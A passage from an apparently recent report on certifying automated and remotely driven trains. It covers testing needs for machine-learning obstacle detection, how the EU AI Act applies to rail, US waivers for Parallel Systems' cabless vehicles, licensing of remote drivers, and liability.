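Two independent channels would greatly reduce the testing needed. The strict hazard standard discussed earlier implied that a detector could miss only about one obstacle in 13,000. To show that directly with 95 percent confidence, a railway would need about 39,000 encounters without a miss. With two channels, each could miss one in 114, and about 340 encounters without a miss by either would be enough.

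But the saving disappears quickly if the channels share weaknesses. Suppose one in a hundred misses has a cause that affects both channels, such as dark clothing against dark ballast. The pair would then miss about one obstacle in 6,000, twice the permitted rate. A few hundred encounters would almost certainly not reveal this. Peleska and colleagues developed a method for testing independence but had not yet evaluated its effectiveness.

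The developer would also have to show that:

- the training and test pictures cover the conditions in which the train will run
- the network recognises an object from the object itself, and not from something that happens to be in the background
- small changes to a picture do not change the result
- a limited set of test obstacles can stand for the unlimited variety of real ones.

The last point is particularly difficult because a neural network may group objects differently from the way people do. The software may treat two fallen branches as quite different even though they look alike to an engineer.

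Peleska and colleagues conclude that freight and metro trains with this design could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not, because there is no experimental evidence on obstacle detection above 120 km/h. Even that limit looks high, since by the cautious formula used earlier a train needs about 860 metres to stop from 120 km/h, nearly three times the distance at which the Oosterhout system detected people. The conclusion therefore holds at that speed only if the authority accepts a train that does as well as a driver and does not require it to stop for everything in its path.

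The analysis also lacks the risk figures that Peleska and colleagues say a real certification would need. Its main value is that an assessor could use it to approve most of the train by familiar methods and concentrate on perception. UL 4600 would not by itself be enough for approval in Europe, because the risk regulation expects standards that the rail sector widely recognises, and a company using another one has to justify it to the assessor.

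The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on the remaining part of the argument, using a driverless regional train as its example. Its researchers proposed listing the known weaknesses of machine learning, such as unrepresentative data or sensitivity to small disturbances, and providing evidence that each is absent or under control. The assessor can then check specific claims instead of one broad claim that the network is safe. This method can't rule out weaknesses missing from the list, so the railway would still need to monitor the system in service.

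### DLR's call for a test field

All these arguments need test results, which are hard to get on a working railway. ARTE, for example, could test obstacle detection only on a fenced track. Spenneberg (2024) describes rail field tests as complex, expensive and slow, and explains how AutomatedTrain is trying to reduce their number by using other test environments.

*Automatisiertes Fahren*, a September 2026 summary by the German disaster-prevention association DKKV, reported that DLR was calling for a test field for highly automated and remotely driven trains. DLR set out its view in *Wer fährt den Zug von morgen?* (2026), an interview with the rail expert Gert Bikker. According to the summary, sensors must work in darkness, rain, snow and fog, and large-scale use requires standard test procedures, clear safety requirements and suitable approval processes as well as better technology. DLR also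 sees a use for small automated vehicles on branch lines.

DLR would test critical situations first in simulation and then under conditions as realistic as possible. The car industry developed this approach because there are too many combinations of weather, light and obstacles to test them all on the road. The manufacturer states the conditions in which the system may operate, and the test cases come from those conditions.

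A test field would help most with rare obstacles. A team staging 20 encounters a day could complete the example's 340 in 17 days, whereas a train in ordinary service might take decades to meet as many. The 39,000 encounters needed for a single channel would still take more than five years, so simulation would have to supply much of the evidence. DLR does this kind of research and would benefit from such a site, but its argument is sound. If several manufacturers ran the same tests in the same place, an authority could also compare their results, which it cannot do with the trials so far.

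### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to main-line trains only indirectly. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the resulting text. The Act lists the directive on rail interoperability in Section B of its first annex, and most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B laws.

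Instead, under Article 106, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI "into account" when it writes rail rules about AI safety components. Those requirements cover matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026. The Act's rule for classifying such components as high-risk applies from 2 August 2028, but trains do not have to meet the whole Act by that date.

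A manufacturer therefore doesn't need separate AI approval for an obstacle detector on a main-line train, which avoids two authorities judging the same braking decision by different rules. The drawback is that the Act leaves the details to future rail rules, and the phrase "into account" gives the Commission considerable freedom over how strict to make them.

Under the new *Article 60a*, real-world tests of AI in Section B products must comply with the law for their sector, so a rail trial must still follow rail law.

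Metros appear to fall outside this arrangement because the interoperability directive does not cover them. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not railways. A machine-learning obstacle detector on a metro would therefore depend mainly on national approval.

The same list does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. This could cover software that checks whether a remote operator is paying attention, in which case the Act's requirements would apply directly from 2 December 2027. A railway operator could therefore face stricter direct duties for this software than for AI that monitors the track.

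### Parallel Systems: 23 conditions for a test

In the United States, the railway regulator took a different approach to vehicles that barely fit its rules. Parallel Systems builds battery-powered rail vehicles that work in pairs, with each pair carrying a shipping container. The vehicles have no cab and do not couple, but several can travel as a group. In a letter of January 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed two small railways in Georgia to test them on 160 miles (257 kilometres) of track.

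The railways had asked for 22 waivers and an exemption from a law on couplers and handholds. Many of the waived rules concern parts the vehicles don't have, such as cab lights and air-brake gauges. The regulator granted them for testing only and attached 23 conditions, including these:

- Staff must protect every level crossing by hand in every phase.
- Each control device must have an emergency stop.
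- The railways must document how long communication can fail before the vehicle brakes automatically.
- They must have a safe way to move a failed vehicle, even though it does not couple.
- They must send the regulator a monthly report on problems and proposed solutions.
- Test crews must have access to toilets, since there is no cab to put one in.

The regulator must approve each of the seven test phases in writing. The tests begin with communication, traction and brakes. The third phase tests remote operation under direct supervision, the sixth tests running among conventional trains, and the seventh tests groups of vehicles.

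Of 155 public comments, 32 supported the plan and 122 raised concerns. The rail union SMART-TD opposed the tests, warning of dangers to its members and the public. The crossing condition addresses one of the main safety concerns but also shows how far the vehicles are from commercial service. According to Railway Age's *Parallel Systems First Commercial Pilot*, the second phase covers 30 miles with 43 crossings, all with flaggers. That is about one crossing every 0.7 miles, and no railway could afford to staff them all permanently.

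Approval in stages suits a new technology because the regulator can stop after any phase and use the results of one phase in the next. But waivers from rules written for locomotives don't establish what other manufacturers' cabless vehicles must achieve. The European method starts from the hazards, so it can handle an unfamiliar design more easily, although it too lacks agreed criteria for perception.

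The railways promised certified engineers and conductors, but certification includes training on the equipment, and the regulations did not yet cover this equipment. As an alternative, the Federal Railroad Administration accepted an additional "Vehicle Supervisor" with an emergency stop.

### Does a person at a desk count as the driver?

The EU's Train Drivers Directive of 2007 defines a driver as someone able and authorised to drive trains safely and responsibly. The definition does not require the driver to sit in the cab, so someone in Utrecht who controls the traction and brakes of a train at Hengelo fits it well. But the detailed rules were written for people on trains and leave several questions open.

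| Subject | Existing EU rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A driver needs a licence and a certificate for particular vehicles and lines | Whether driving by video needs its own qualification |
| Route knowledge | The certificate names the infrastructure the driver may use | How someone covering many lines keeps that knowledge up to date |
| Medical fitness | A medical examination at least every three years up to age 55, then every year | Whether desk work needs different standards, for example on motion sickness |
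| Working hours | Crews on cross-border services may drive for up to nine hours by day and eight by night | Whether someone at a desk belongs to a train crew, and how long they may drive by video without a break |

Someone who temporarily cannot work in a cab might be able to drive from a desk, like several participants in the Dutch trial. If the law applied every cab requirement to the desk, it would exclude some of these people for no good reason. The cab requirements might also not cover problems that occur only at the desk, such as the symptoms some Dutch drivers reported.

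Supervision is harder to classify than remote driving. A person who watches a fleet and calls for help when a train stops does a controller's job. But in the Dutch tests with ATO, the person in Utrecht could also correct the train's reading of a signal, and a mistake might have sent the train past a red signal. Anyone whose decisions can have that effect should be qualified as a driver, even if they never operate the train's controls.

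Funke and colleagues require a responsible remote operator to answer every emergency call. Each train in a shared fleet therefore needs a named operator at all times, even while it runs automatically. Their list of functions for a remote-driving system includes separate steps for requesting, validating, granting, refusing and releasing control. If the system records the time of each step, investigators can establish who was in control when something went wrong.

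### Who pays, and who is to blame

Where the driver sits should make little difference to an injured passenger's claim. EU passenger-rights rules generally make the train company liable for injuries caused by railway operation, and the passenger does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. There are exceptions, such as when the company could not have avoided the consequences of another person's actions. National law covers claims by people hit at a level crossing.

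The company can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This should make it easier for an injured person to claim directly against the manufacturer of a faulty obstacle detector. It helps less in settling cases where a slow mobile network, a poor camera and a tired operator all contributed.

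National law decides individual blame, and a remote operator is vulnerable to it. Brandenburger's principle that whoever carries out an action should be responsible for it is a sensible starting point. But it would be unfair to blame an operator for not correcting a signal reading that arrived one second before the train reached the signal. If a company wants its operators to be the last safeguard, it has to give them enough time and information to act.

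A reliable record would help distinguish an operator's mistake from a technical fault. The design by Peleska and colleagues includes a recorder for the central computer's safety decisions. A remotely driven train also needs a time-stamped recording of what appeared on the operator's screen, because the train's own camera could record a clear red signal even if the picture reached the operator late or the signal looked yellow on the screen.
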